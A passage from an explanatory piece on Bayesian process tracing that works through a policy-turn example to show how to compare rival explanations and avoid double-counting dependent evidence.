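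A more serious problem is that the "if it is false" column combines explanations that predict different things. Necessity could be false because the hope of growth caused the turn, or because Trump's election did. Fairfield and Charman therefore compare a claim with specific rivals. The growth explanation predicts a similar turn abroad, perhaps with a probability of 0.9. The election explanation predicts nothing about France in early 2024, so its figure might be 0.3, the same as for necessity. With those figures, evidence from other countries doesn't help distinguish the scandals from the election as the cause. That takes evidence from Washington, such as Trump's early promise in Iowa, which the example leaves out.

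The contribution claim needs a separate calculation for each decision it covers. *Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2016) proposes this sort of calculation for claims that a public programme contributed to a result, because current approaches give evaluators little guidance on how strongly their data support such claims. Here the claim might be that the scandals caused one recommendation to be removed from the action plan. The alternative explanations would be that Sacks would have removed it anyway, or that nobody proposed it.

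The easiest mistake in this arithmetic is to treat related evidence as independent. Suppose an analyst gave Britain, France, the EU and India a row each, all with the ratio of 0.375. Together they would cut the chance of necessity from 50% to 2%. But these governments faced the same investment boom and met at the same summits. Once we know that three of them turned, the fourth turning is not very surprising whether or not the necessity claim is true, so the fourth ratio should be close to 1.

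Each new piece of evidence should be judged as if the earlier ones were already known. This affects even the two real rows in the table. If the scandals were necessary in Washington while other countries turned for different reasons, reputation was not the only cause, and the 2026 measures are less surprising. Raising their probability from 0.3 to 0.45 for that reason would leave the probability that the scandals were necessary at 22% instead of 16%.

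The same mistake can inflate evidence in favour of the claim. Fairfield and Charman describe an informant who tells a story that a newspaper printed seven months earlier. The informant may have got the story from the newspaper, which would make the two a single source. Similarly, two officials' memos blaming the scandals would seem to raise the chance that the scandals were necessary for the policy turn from 16% to 99%, but if one official had copied the other, the second memo would add almost nothing.
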